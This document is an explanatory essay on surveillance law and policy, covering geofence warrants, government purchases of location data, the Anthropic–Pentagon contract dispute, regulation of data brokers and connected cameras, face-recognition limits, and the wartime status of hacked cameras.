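Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that *Carpenter* did not cover these facts. The police had asked for two hours of data centred on a public place, and Chatrie had chosen to use a service that many Google users do without. Alito compared Google to a travel agency that records a customer's trips with the customer's permission. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined much of this part of the dissent. She did not object to *Carpenter* itself but thought Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed his public movements.

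Alito's best argument is that a list of card payments can reveal visits to a psychiatrist or a political group, yet the third-party doctrine still applies to bank records. The majority didn't fully explain why a phone's record of a visit deserves more protection than the record of a card payment made during the same visit. One possible answer is that a phone records everywhere its owner goes, including places where they spend nothing, but that difference will shrink as people pay for more things by phone.

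Alito also called the decision pointless for Chatrie. Courts usually admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant is later found invalid. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) agrees that Chatrie will probably gain nothing, but notes that many other apps still collect locations that police could demand, so Google's change to its own storage doesn't make the ruling obsolete.

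The Court sent the case back to the federal appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Jackson and Justice Sonia Sotomayor would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were invalid. Another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, has held that all geofence warrants are unconstitutional because they search so many people without suspicion. The Supreme Court did not say whether it agreed. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains that the Fifth Circuit's reasoning could also prevent police from asking a search engine who looked up a particular poison before a murder.

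*Chatrie* also left open whether plate readers are lawful. The judge in the Norfolk case ruled for the city before *Chatrie* was decided, largely because the cameras left wide gaps in coverage. The residents can now quote Kagan's statement that the Fourth Amendment applies regardless of how much information police obtain. The city can reply that people carry phones into homes and doctors' offices, while plate readers cover only public roads. The city's position is probably stronger for now, but it will weaken if the cameras get close enough together to record whole journeys.

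### Whether buying the data is a search

Agencies get around the warrant requirement by buying data, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. They maintain that *Carpenter* applies when the government forces a company to produce records, not when it buys them. The Pentagon has acknowledged buying commercial data but has not disclosed how much. Its Special Operations Command reportedly bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. In March 2026 the FBI told the Senate that it also buys location data, according to Techdirt's *FBI Tells Senate It’s Still Bypassing 4th Amendment By Purchasing Location Data* (2026).

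The legal case for letting the government buy location data starts with the Fourth Amendment, which restrains the government, not private companies. A broker gathers the data for its own purposes and sells it willingly, often to anyone who pays. A police officer can buy a newspaper or a phone directory without a warrant, and on this view a location file is no different. *End-Running Warrants*, a law journal article, adds that these purchases don't violate existing statutes.

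Critics of these purchases argue that the government learns the same things it would learn with a warrant. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, compared the practice to police paying a landlord $100 for a spare key instead of getting a warrant. In *Government Purchases of Private Data*, Tokson (2024) argues that the Constitution already protects much of the data agencies buy. He found that most agencies had concluded otherwise, though some accepted that the Fourth Amendment applied.

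Laperruque's comparison has a weakness. A landlord normally has no right to let police into a tenant's home, but a broker will claim that app users agreed to the sale, so much may depend on what counts as agreement. Joan pressed "allow" to get a forecast, and a paragraph in the app's privacy policy may have mentioned "partners". Kagan's doubts about Google's prompts suggest that the majority might not accept this as permission to give the government data about her movements. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that the ruling leaves open what kind of consent makes location data truly shared. Gorsuch might be harder to persuade, because he relied partly on Google's promise to protect the data from unauthorised disclosure, and an app whose terms allow resale makes no such promise.

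*Chatrie* makes the government's position harder to defend, since it would be odd to require a warrant when police demand two hours of someone's movements but not when they buy two years' worth. But the majority wrote repeatedly about police demanding records, so a lower court could reasonably limit the ruling to demands. According to Resch, no court has directly decided whether the government needs a warrant to buy location data. One reason may be that defendants often don't learn that purchased data led police to them, so they can't challenge it.

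### Internal rules and bills in Congress

Without a court ruling, the main limits on intelligence agencies are their own rules. A 2024 policy calls for extra safeguards when commercial data are "sensitive". Data can count as sensitive if they contain more than a minimal amount of information establishing Americans' "pattern of life" over an extended period. But each agency decides whether a dataset meets this test and which safeguards to use. A file of short traces from a million people might not count as sensitive, even though an analyst could join it to next month's file to build longer traces.

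In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on the intelligence agencies' data purchases, including some figures on sensitive data and spending. Sherman (2026) argues in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* that Congress should require the same openness from federal law enforcement.

The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, but the Senate never took it up. The bill would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign governments and private companies could have kept buying the same records. This is a fair objection to relying on the bill alone. But a foreign government usually can't arrest Americans or refuse them a licence, so Americans have separate reasons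 to restrict their own government.

A newer bipartisan bill, the Government Surveillance Reform Act, would require warrants for such purchases. Its supporters hoped to pass it along with the renewal of Section 702, which lets agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. Congress couldn't agree on a renewal, and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026. A court had already approved the programme's annual certifications, so the surveillance can probably continue until about March 2027. This removes much of the pressure that might have forced a compromise on purchases.

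### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon's purchases were also at issue in a contract dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and Claude went into use on classified systems. The contract prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the language, and the company refused. On 3 March he formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

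Anthropic based its argument about surveillance on how the law treats purchased data. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said agencies could buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could combine these scattered records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life", automatically and on a massive scale, and a promise to obey the law would not prevent this if the law allowed it.

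The Pentagon's chief technology officer replied that law and policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans, so the contract needed no further restriction. Officials also objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations its product could support. That objection has some merit, since voters can remove a government but have no say over a company's terms of use. A contract also gives the public only weak protection, because the buyer can find another supplier. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for lawful use on classified networks.

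The two sides may have meant different things by "mass surveillance". Just Security reports that the Pentagon doesn't count large-scale purchases of commercial data as mass domestic surveillance. If so, the Pentagon could have given its assurance sincerely and still been free to do what Amodei described. Public accounts of the dispute don't show that the Pentagon had used Claude this way or planned to.

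OpenAI has said that its agreement with the Pentagon bans mass domestic surveillance. The first terms it published allowed all lawful purposes and referred to existing laws on private information. After criticism, the company announced additional wording in March 2026 that barred intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. As written, this addresses Amodei's concern more directly than a general promise to follow the law. But a search for foreign agents could process millions of Americans' records without intentionally targeting any of them, so the protection depends largely on how the Pentagon interprets "intentional" and whether OpenAI can check compliance.

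Agencies could build patterns of life from purchased data long before language models, using software that matched names, phone numbers and other shared identifiers. Language models also let an analyst start from a description, such as people likely to attend a particular protest, and search messages and reports that nobody has sorted into categories. The answers would be least reliable when few people fit the description, because of the same base-rate problem that affects anomaly detectors. Just Security cites a study in which five models overestimated the chance that their answers were right by 20% to 60%. An analyst who can't tell a confident wrong answer from a right one may put an innocent person on a watchlist.

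Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. In August 2026 a federal judge in California found that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which involved a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block uses that officials considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

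The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Anthropic said it was considering further review. Neither case depended on whether the government may buy Americans' locations in bulk and analyse them with AI, so a final victory for either side would leave that question to Congress or another court.

### Limits on the companies that sell

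Rules for sellers avoid the objection that if the government stopped buying location data, others would buy it instead. In January 2024 the FTC announced its first ban on a broker's sale of sensitive location data, in an order against X-Mode and its successor, Outlogic. Later orders covered Gravy Analytics, Venntel and Mobilewalla. In the Mobilewalla case, the FTC also challenged keeping data from advertising auctions for other purposes. The orders restrict the sale of data about visits to places such as clinics, churches and military sites.

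The orders bind only the companies named, and the one against Gravy and Venntel has exceptions for national security and law enforcement. Even when visits to sensitive places are deleted, the remaining data can reveal them. Joan's trace would still show her driving towards the kidney clinic every Wednesday, followed by a three-hour gap and her drive home.

Phone companies face separate rules. In June 2026 the Supreme Court backed, by 8–1, the telecoms regulator's effort to fine AT&T and Verizon over the sale of customers' locations, as Bode, Cushing and Masnick report on the technology site Techdirt. The ruling helps protect location records from phone masts, but most of the data in the three disclosures came from apps.

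Several states have gone further than the FTC. *Privacy on the Map (Part 2)* (Alajaji, 2026) lists new limits on the trade in Connecticut, Maryland, New Jersey, Oregon and Virginia. Maryland and Oregon ban the sale of precise locations even if the user consents, so it no longer matters there whether pressing "allow" counts as consent. Both laws define a location as precise if it places someone within 1,750 feet (about 533 metres). Brokers can still sell coarser data. Almost everyone in the Japanese release was easy to single out, even though it recorded locations only to 500-metre squares. Somewhat larger areas would probably still leave most people unique, though they would make it much harder to find anyone's home.

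A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 restricts sales of location data to China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela, and to people and companies tied to them. It covers precise locations from more than 1,000 American devices. The New York Times file included about 12,000 times that many. For listed areas around sensitive government sites, the rule covers any amount of location data. It applies even if the seller has removed names or encrypted the records. A separate law from 2024 bars brokers from transferring Americans' sensitive data to four of these countries. An adversary could still buy the data through a front company in another country. The rule requires sellers to make other foreign buyers promise not to pass the data on, but a front company could break that promise.

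In Europe, the GDPR already requires a legal basis, usually consent, for selling a person's location data. Norway's data protection authority fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data, including locations, with advertisers without valid consent. After the German investigation, the data protection authority in North Rhine-Westphalia intervened against the popular weather app Wetter Online, which stopped passing on users' exact locations.

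Such cases deal with one app at a time, while the German sample alone covered up to 11 million advertising IDs. The journalists got the sample for free from a US broker about six years after the GDPR took effect. European regulators can investigate the apps and advertising companies within their reach, but they have much less power over a foreign broker that already has a copy of the data.

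## Rules and safeguards for civilian cameras and sensors

European regulators could do little about a foreign broker that already had a copy of the German location data. Governments have more power over cameras because the law can set conditions for whoever sells, installs and runs them. Rules can govern how data are collected and stored, who can access them, how software analyses them, and how people act on the results.

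Rules that apply early prevent misuse by more people. Hackers, corrupt officers and data buyers can't get a picture that was never taken. Neither can an officer with a good reason to look, so early rules also tend to prevent the most legitimate uses.

| Where the rule acts | An existing rule | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | Washington state bans plate readers near clinics and places of worship | Nobody can steal a record that doesn't exist, though a phone may still record the visit | Police lose sightings near those places |
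| Storage | New Hampshire police must delete plates that match no alert within three minutes | A single theft exposes almost no history | Police can't search past records after a crime |
| Access | The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers to secure connected products | None yet, as the main duties start in December 2027 | Dearer products |
| Analysis | The EU's AI Act bans most live face recognition by police in public places | No public measure of its effect | Slower searches for wanted people |
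| Use | Illinois restricts the sharing of plate data for immigration enforcement | A state audit caught a breach in 2025 | Somebody has to keep checking |

Hardly anyone has measured what these rules achieve, partly because a theft that a rule prevented leaves no trace.

### Whether to build the network

Cameras prevent some crime. In a 2019 review of 40 years of research, the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues found that crime fell by about 13% in places with cameras, compared with similar places without them. The effect was largest in car parks, and cameras made no clear difference to violent crime. Schemes in which somebody watched the screens reduced crime more than those that only recorded. The review did not measure how often footage helped police solve crimes afterwards.

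There is also good evidence that cameras make roads safer. A 2010 review by Cochrane, a research network that pools the results of studies, found that crashes causing death or serious injury fell by 11% to 44% near speed cameras. A control-room operator who sees a crash can also send an ambulance before anyone calls.

Most of these benefits require much less data than a modern network collects. A fixed speed camera can be set to photograph only drivers who break the limit. An operator sending an ambulance to an overturned car needs a live picture, but doesn't need to store it or know whose car it is. A car park needs a few days of recordings from one site. Following a person or vehicle across a whole city is useful mainly for finding someone in particular, such as a fugitive or an abducted child. These cases are very important but rare, and preparing for them requires recording everyone else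 too.

A city that builds such a network also can't be sure how it will be used or by whom. A council may approve cameras for finding stolen cars and then discover that a software update lets police search for people by their clothing, as Flock's FreeForm does. The next government will inherit the cameras, and a foreign intruder can use any of the network's capabilities, which is why the surveillance researcher Conor Healy thought Iran's cameras had exposed the country's own leaders.

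A city that limits its own cameras does little to stop intruders from watching a single spot, because private cameras are everywhere. The camera that hackers used to watch Israeli troops belonged to a chicken farmer. But to follow someone across town through private cameras, intruders have to get into many separate systems, while a central network would give them access to all its cameras at once. The argument against building therefore applies most strongly to connecting cameras and making them searchable. Ordinary cameras at car parks and dangerous junctions are easy to justify, but a citywide system that recognises everyone is much harder, particularly for a government that can't keep intruders out of it.

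### Cutting storage from 30 days to three

If a thief copies everything on a camera network's server once and leaves, the operator's retention limit determines how much footage the thief gets. Keeping footage for three days instead of 30 reduces the stolen history by 90%. A three-day store from a camera outside Joan's kidney clinic would include at most one of her Wednesday visits, and on four days out of seven it would include none.

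An intruder who stays also collects new footage every day. The total exposed is

days exposed = R + T

where R is the number of days the operator keeps footage and T is the number of days the intruder stays.

| Intruder's stay | Days exposed with 30-day storage | Days exposed with 3-day storage | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy only | 30 | 3 | 90% |
| One week | 37 | 10 | 73% |
| 30 days | 60 | 33 | 45% |
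| One year | 395 | 368 | 7% |
| Three years | 1,125 | 1,098 | 2% |

Israel reportedly had access to Tehran's cameras for years, so limiting how long footage was stored would have made almost no difference there. Detecting the intrusion sooner would have helped far more. If a system stores footage for 30 days, an intruder removed after a week can get 37 days of footage, compared with 395 days for one who stays a year.

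Retention limits are still useful, because many thefts of footage are quick and many of the people who misuse it are insiders looking at old recordings. In 2020 the European Data Protection Board advised that operators should usually erase video after a few days, and that they need stronger reasons for keeping it beyond 72 hours. The main drawback is for people who discover a crime late. A family that returns from two weeks' holiday to a burgled house may find that a three-day system has already deleted the footage of the burglary. Operators can reduce this problem by letting police preserve particular footage quickly, but that helps only if someone knows to ask before it is erased.

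A retention limit also has to cover everything that software derives from the footage. An operator who deletes video after three days but keeps the plate numbers and face embeddings for a year still has the data that is easiest to search.

### What the EU, UK and US require of new cameras

Common weaknesses in cameras include weak passwords, outdated software and direct exposure to the internet, according to Israel's cyber directorate, The Jerusalem Post reports. Owners could fix most of these problems but often don't. Paul Marrapese, a security researcher who in 2019 found serious flaws in millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells, told Scientific American that people have "probably never" checked whether their household devices are up to date. Product-security laws therefore shift much of the work from owners to manufacturers.

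The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) goes furthest. It covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, makers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws. They must also protect stored and transmitted data, for example by encrypting it, and must normally provide free security updates. A device may process only the data its intended purpose requires.

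That last duty will not stop companies from selling intrusive cameras, because a camera designed to recognise faces needs face data. The act regulates how securely the camera handles that data. It also classes home security cameras as "important" products, which face stricter checks before sale. A traffic camera sold to cities doesn't obviously belong in that category, so its maker may be able to do its own assessment. A doorbell camera could therefore face stricter checks than a traffic camera that films thousands of drivers a day.

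Some duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act already apply. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the problem, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to national cyber response teams and normally to the EU's cybersecurity agency. In a 2023 open letter, dozens of security experts objected that this would give governments a running list of unrepaired flaws, which their own spies might exploit. The risk is real, since intelligence agencies are among the main users of hacked cameras. In exceptional cases, the team that receives a report can delay passing it on, but that team still knows about the flaw.

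Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 requires much less. Since April 2024 it has banned common default passwords on consumer devices. Makers must also publish a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The law sets no minimum period, so a company can comply by promising a very short one. It also doesn't cover cameras sold only to businesses and public bodies, which probably excludes many street cameras.

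The United States has no similar general law. Its federal label for secure devices, the Cyber Trust Mark, is voluntary and covers only consumer wireless products. The company first chosen to run the scheme withdrew after the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, examined its connections to China, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026). In August 2026 the FCC conditionally approved two more organisations to issue labels, but they could not yet issue any, according to its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Conditionally Approved Cybersecurity Label Administrators* (2026). They first needed accreditation, which depended on standards the FCC had not yet adopted.

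American procurement bans are firmer. A 2018 law stopped federal agencies from buying security cameras made by the Chinese companies Hikvision and Dahua, and later from contracting with businesses that use them. In 2022 the FCC decided to stop approving the companies' new models meant for security uses for sale in the United States. The best argument for such bans is that a hostile state could get help from the manufacturer. Matt Brown, a security researcher, told Scientific American that intelligence services sometimes become the supplier themselves or tamper with equipment in transit, and no password policy would protect a buyer from that. But these bans don't secure cameras from trusted companies, which are still easy to break into if their passwords are old.

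### The cameras these laws miss

About 1.2 billion internet-connected cameras are already in place. Under the European Union's *Article 69 Transitional provisions* (2024), products that reached the market before 11 December 2027 must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements only if somebody substantially modifies them after that date. An ordinary security update generally doesn't count as a substantial modification. A city could therefore install a camera in 2026 and run it until 2036 without ever having to bring it under the Act's main requirements.

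If cameras last ten years on average and owners replace a tenth of them each year, half of those in use at the end of 2032 will still be older than the rules. The British law has the same gap for cameras bought before April 2024, and the American bans don't require homes, shops or cities to take down cameras they already have.

The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that the EU requires makers to report exploited flaws in older products, even ones they no longer support, although they don't have to search their past products for problems. The duty to repair flaws ends with the support period. The maker of a discontinued camera may therefore have to tell the authorities that hackers are using a flaw in it, but not have to fix the flaw. A city can still act on that information by disconnecting the cameras.

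It makes more sense to start by replacing cameras that overlook military bases, ministries and the homes of people at risk, along with any that no longer get updates. Replacing all old cameras at once would be expensive and would waste many that are harmless. To replace them in stages, a government needs a list of its cameras and who is responsible for each, and compiling that list costs much less than replacing them all.

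### Separate networks, encryption, logs and audits

A city can put its cameras on their own network, separate from the internet and from office computers. *Countering Ubiquitous Technical Surveillance*, a national working group's 2025 advice for local police, says many small and medium-sized American police agencies may rely on their city's computer system instead of running their own. It warns that the city's technical staff may not understand police security needs. If police and office systems aren't properly separated, an intruder who gets into an office computer can move on to police systems. In May 2024 a ransomware group attacked the city of Wichita, Kansas, and stole data that potentially included sensitive information about witnesses, victims and suspects in 77,000 police cases. The working group doesn't blame the theft on the layout of Wichita's network.

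Attackers have also used cameras installed without the security staff's oversight to get into the internal networks of companies and public bodies, according to a summary of the Wall Street Journal's findings. Israel's cyber directorate said it had blocked 50 attempts on cameras that could have led to wider break-ins.

Isolating a camera network can make its operators complacent. Brown suspects that Iran's cameras were on a closed network, and says that designers of such networks often leave the cameras without passwords because they assume no attacker will get inside. An intruder who does get in can then reach every camera. A well-designed system would also require a login for each group of cameras, so that an intruder at one junction can't see the rest of the city. Separate logins are inconvenient, especially in an emergency, when an operator may need many cameras quickly.

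Encryption protects footage from someone who taps a cable or steals a disk. It kept the hackers who took Flock's camera out of much of the most sensitive storage. But it doesn't stop someone from misusing a valid login, because the system decrypts the footage for anyone who logs in with one. If the camera's owner holds the only key, the company that stores the footage can't look at it or hand it over, but it also can't search it for a missing child.

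Access logs help with misuse that encryption can't prevent. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to record access to data but lets users turn this off, so the rules should forbid cities from turning it off. Logs are useful only if someone reviews them. Two members of a criminal group called ViLE, whom US courts sentenced in 2025, used a police officer's stolen login to enter a federal database and threatened people with the information they found. The log would show a real officer's name, so a reviewer would have to notice that the officer was off duty or had no connection with the people searched for.

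Independent auditors can look for improper searches by checking a random sample. Suppose that one search in 1,000 is improper. An auditor who examines 500 searches has about a 39% chance of finding at least one improper search, since 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39. To have a 95% chance, the auditor needs to examine nearly 3,000. Checking that many by hand is slow but feasible for a state auditor, who can also pick out searches that look odd. The auditor needs the logs and case files but usually not the footage, so fewer people have access to it.

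### When the camera does the analysis

A camera that analyses pictures itself can send much less data to the network. A junction camera might count cars and transmit only "412 vehicles between eight and nine", then discard the video. An intruder who reached the server would learn nothing about any individual driver. When an operator needs only totals, this works better than collecting everything and adding noise to the published figures, because the operator never collects the private data.

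The same technology can make a theft worse, because some cameras send plate numbers or face embeddings along with the video. Suppose a camera produces two megabits of video per second, or about 21.6 gigabytes a day, and turns each of the 10,000 faces it records that day into an embedding of 512 four-byte numbers. The embeddings would total about 20 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the size of the video. They are therefore quicker to steal and easier to overlook in network traffic, and the thief doesn't have to process any footage. The people recorded also can't change their faces the way they would change a stolen password.

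A buyer should therefore judge a system's privacy by what leaves the camera, rather than by whether processing happens on the device. Sending only a count is safest. If police need to find a wanted car, the camera can hold the list of wanted plates, compare each passing car and send only the matches. But every camera then contains a copy of the list, so someone who steals a camera may learn whom the police are looking for. Sending every face or plate to a central server gives police the most flexibility but also exposes the most data to an intruder.

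### Limits on face recognition and on AI models

The EU's AI Act restricts remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing features such as their faces with a database. Since February 2025 it has banned police from doing this live in public places, with some exceptions. Police may still do it to find missing people or particular victims of crimes such as abduction and trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine terrorist threat, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. National law must permit each use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, though in an urgent case police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours.

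"Live" includes short delays, so police can't avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes. The rules for later searches of recorded footage are looser. From December 2027, police looking for a suspect this way will generally need approval within 48 hours, and they may not run untargeted searches with the technology. The act also bans companies from building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet or camera footage.

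These rules would prevent a police force from openly copying Iran's use of face recognition on the subway, but they would do little about several methods in the earlier cases. A licence plate isn't a biometric feature, so the ban doesn't stop police from following Joan's car across a city. A search for an orange vest probably isn't biometric identification either. The act also exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and a foreign intelligence service that has broken into the cameras won't seek a European judge's authorisation.

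Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies also forbid various kinds of surveillance, including tracking or profiling people without their permission. When a model runs on the developer's computers, the company can look for suspicious use and close an account. This probably deters casual stalkers and companies with a reputation to lose. Enforcement depends on the developer's judgement and on which customers get exceptions, a question at the centre of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

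The policies are much weaker for models that anyone can download. Meta's terms for its Llama models also forbid gathering private information about people unlawfully, but Meta can't see what a user does on a private computer. Following people through cameras hardly needs a language model. Free software for detecting people, reading plates and comparing faces has been available for years, so even a perfectly enforced rule for chatbots wouldn't prevent most of this tracking. Restricting access to the footage protects people regardless of which model an intruder uses.

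### Whether a hacked camera becomes a lawful target

In war, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. An object counts as one only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and putting it out of action offers a definite military advantage at the time. CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, a guide from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, explains that an attacker has to apply both conditions case by case. If there is doubt about whether a normally civilian object is helping the military, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

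A hacked camera can pass the first test whatever its owner intended. If Russia used a webcam in Kyiv to correct its missile fire, the webcam was contributing to Russian military action. But Russia had no reason to destroy it, and Ukraine, which had a reason to stop it, could block the connection. The side that wants to disable a hacked camera usually controls the street it is on. Even when it doesn't, it must take feasible precautions, and disconnecting the camera is nearly always less harmful than bombing the building it is attached to. The owner, who may not know about the hack, doesn't become a fighter because of it.

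Bombing is a more serious risk when a government uses civilian cameras for its own forces. If an army watches for enemy troops through traffic cameras, the enemy has a reason to destroy them and can't simply unplug them. Destroying one camera among thousands would seldom help much. The control room or server that gathers the pictures is a more likely target, so centralising a network could endanger the people who work there or live next door.

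Lawyers disagree about how early a civilian object loses its protection from attack. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US military academy at West Point, argues that civilian infrastructure can qualify as a military objective because of its intended or potential military use, before anyone has shown that an enemy is using it. The article discusses satellites, data centres and 3D printers. The same argument could cover almost any camera, since many overlook roads that soldiers might use. The article warns against presuming that such objects are targets, and accepts that destroying one server may offer no military advantage if copies exist elsewhere.

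Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, describes a similar disagreement over bridges and railways. Yoram Dinstein suggests that these become military objectives automatically once fighting starts, because troops could use them. Michael Schmitt requires a "reasonable likelihood" of military use. Schmitt's test works much better for cameras. A camera facing a military airfield might meet it, but one in a school corridor almost certainly wouldn't. Just Security notes that an attacker who has shown that one bridge is a military objective must still assess the next bridge separately. By the same reasoning, an army could not lawfully treat every camera in a city as a target just because the enemy had used a few.

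Hathaway, Khan and Revkin argue in the Yale Law Journal that decades of attacks on "dual-use" objects have blurred the line that protects civilians. International law has no such category between civilian and military objects, as the West Point authors also acknowledge. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that an object meeting the definition of a military objective loses its civilian protection even if civilians still depend on it. The attacker must then weigh the harm to those civilians, and must verify the target just as the law requires for attacks on people.

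The law offers much less guidance on the hacking itself. Germany, quoted by CCDCOE, holds that merely entering a foreign network and copying data isn't an "attack". On that view, the rules on attacks did not prohibit watching through Tehran's cameras, though they did apply to the missiles that followed. On a broader reading, every military operation, even one that causes no damage, must be directed only at military objectives. Not every state accepts this as binding custom, and a ban on armies looking through civilian cameras would be very hard to enforce.

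### What a state must do for its own civilians

States also have duties as defenders under Article 58 of Additional Protocol I. As far as is feasible, they must keep military objectives away from crowded areas and take other precautions to protect civilians from the dangers of military operations. The United States, Israel and Iran haven't ratified the protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross considers these duties binding on all states under customary law.

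It is unclear how the duties apply to computer networks. In *Taking care against the computer*, McKenzie and Massingham argue for a broad reading that covers operations which cause no direct physical damage. Hacking a street camera, for example, breaks nothing but may help an enemy aim a missile at a building with civilians inside. McKenzie and Massingham recommend keeping military and civilian networks entirely separate where possible, but accept that much of the internet is too interconnected for that.

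A national or institutional position paper in the Cyber Policy Portal, a database of states' cyber policies, adds that some precautions may have to start in peacetime. It also advises states to avoid involving civilians in military cyber operations. Residents who use an app designed for sending the army pictures of enemy troops could lose their legal protection while they take part, a risk the owner of a hacked camera doesn't face. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) similarly argues that peacetime decisions about where to put data centres and how to protect them may determine how much danger civilians face once war begins. Such decisions include whether a government stores a whole city's footage in one building.

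Reasonable precautions for cameras would include knowing where they are, keeping military users off civilian networks and having a tested way to switch off the most dangerous views. Ukraine was sensible to secure or disconnect risky cameras, as Israel was to have the farmer's camera turned away from its troops. But an enemy may already have learned a patrol's timetable by the time somebody moves the camera.

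Switching off traffic cameras during an air raid could make it harder for an enemy to check the damage, but it may also leave ambulance drivers unable to see which roads are open. A state can instead restrict the feed to emergency crews on a separate network, but it would have to build that network before the raid. McKenzie and Massingham also suggest digital markings that identify protected systems, much as a red cross marks a hospital. A marking might persuade a law-abiding army not to disable a city's emergency cameras, but it would give a spy no reason to stop watching through them.
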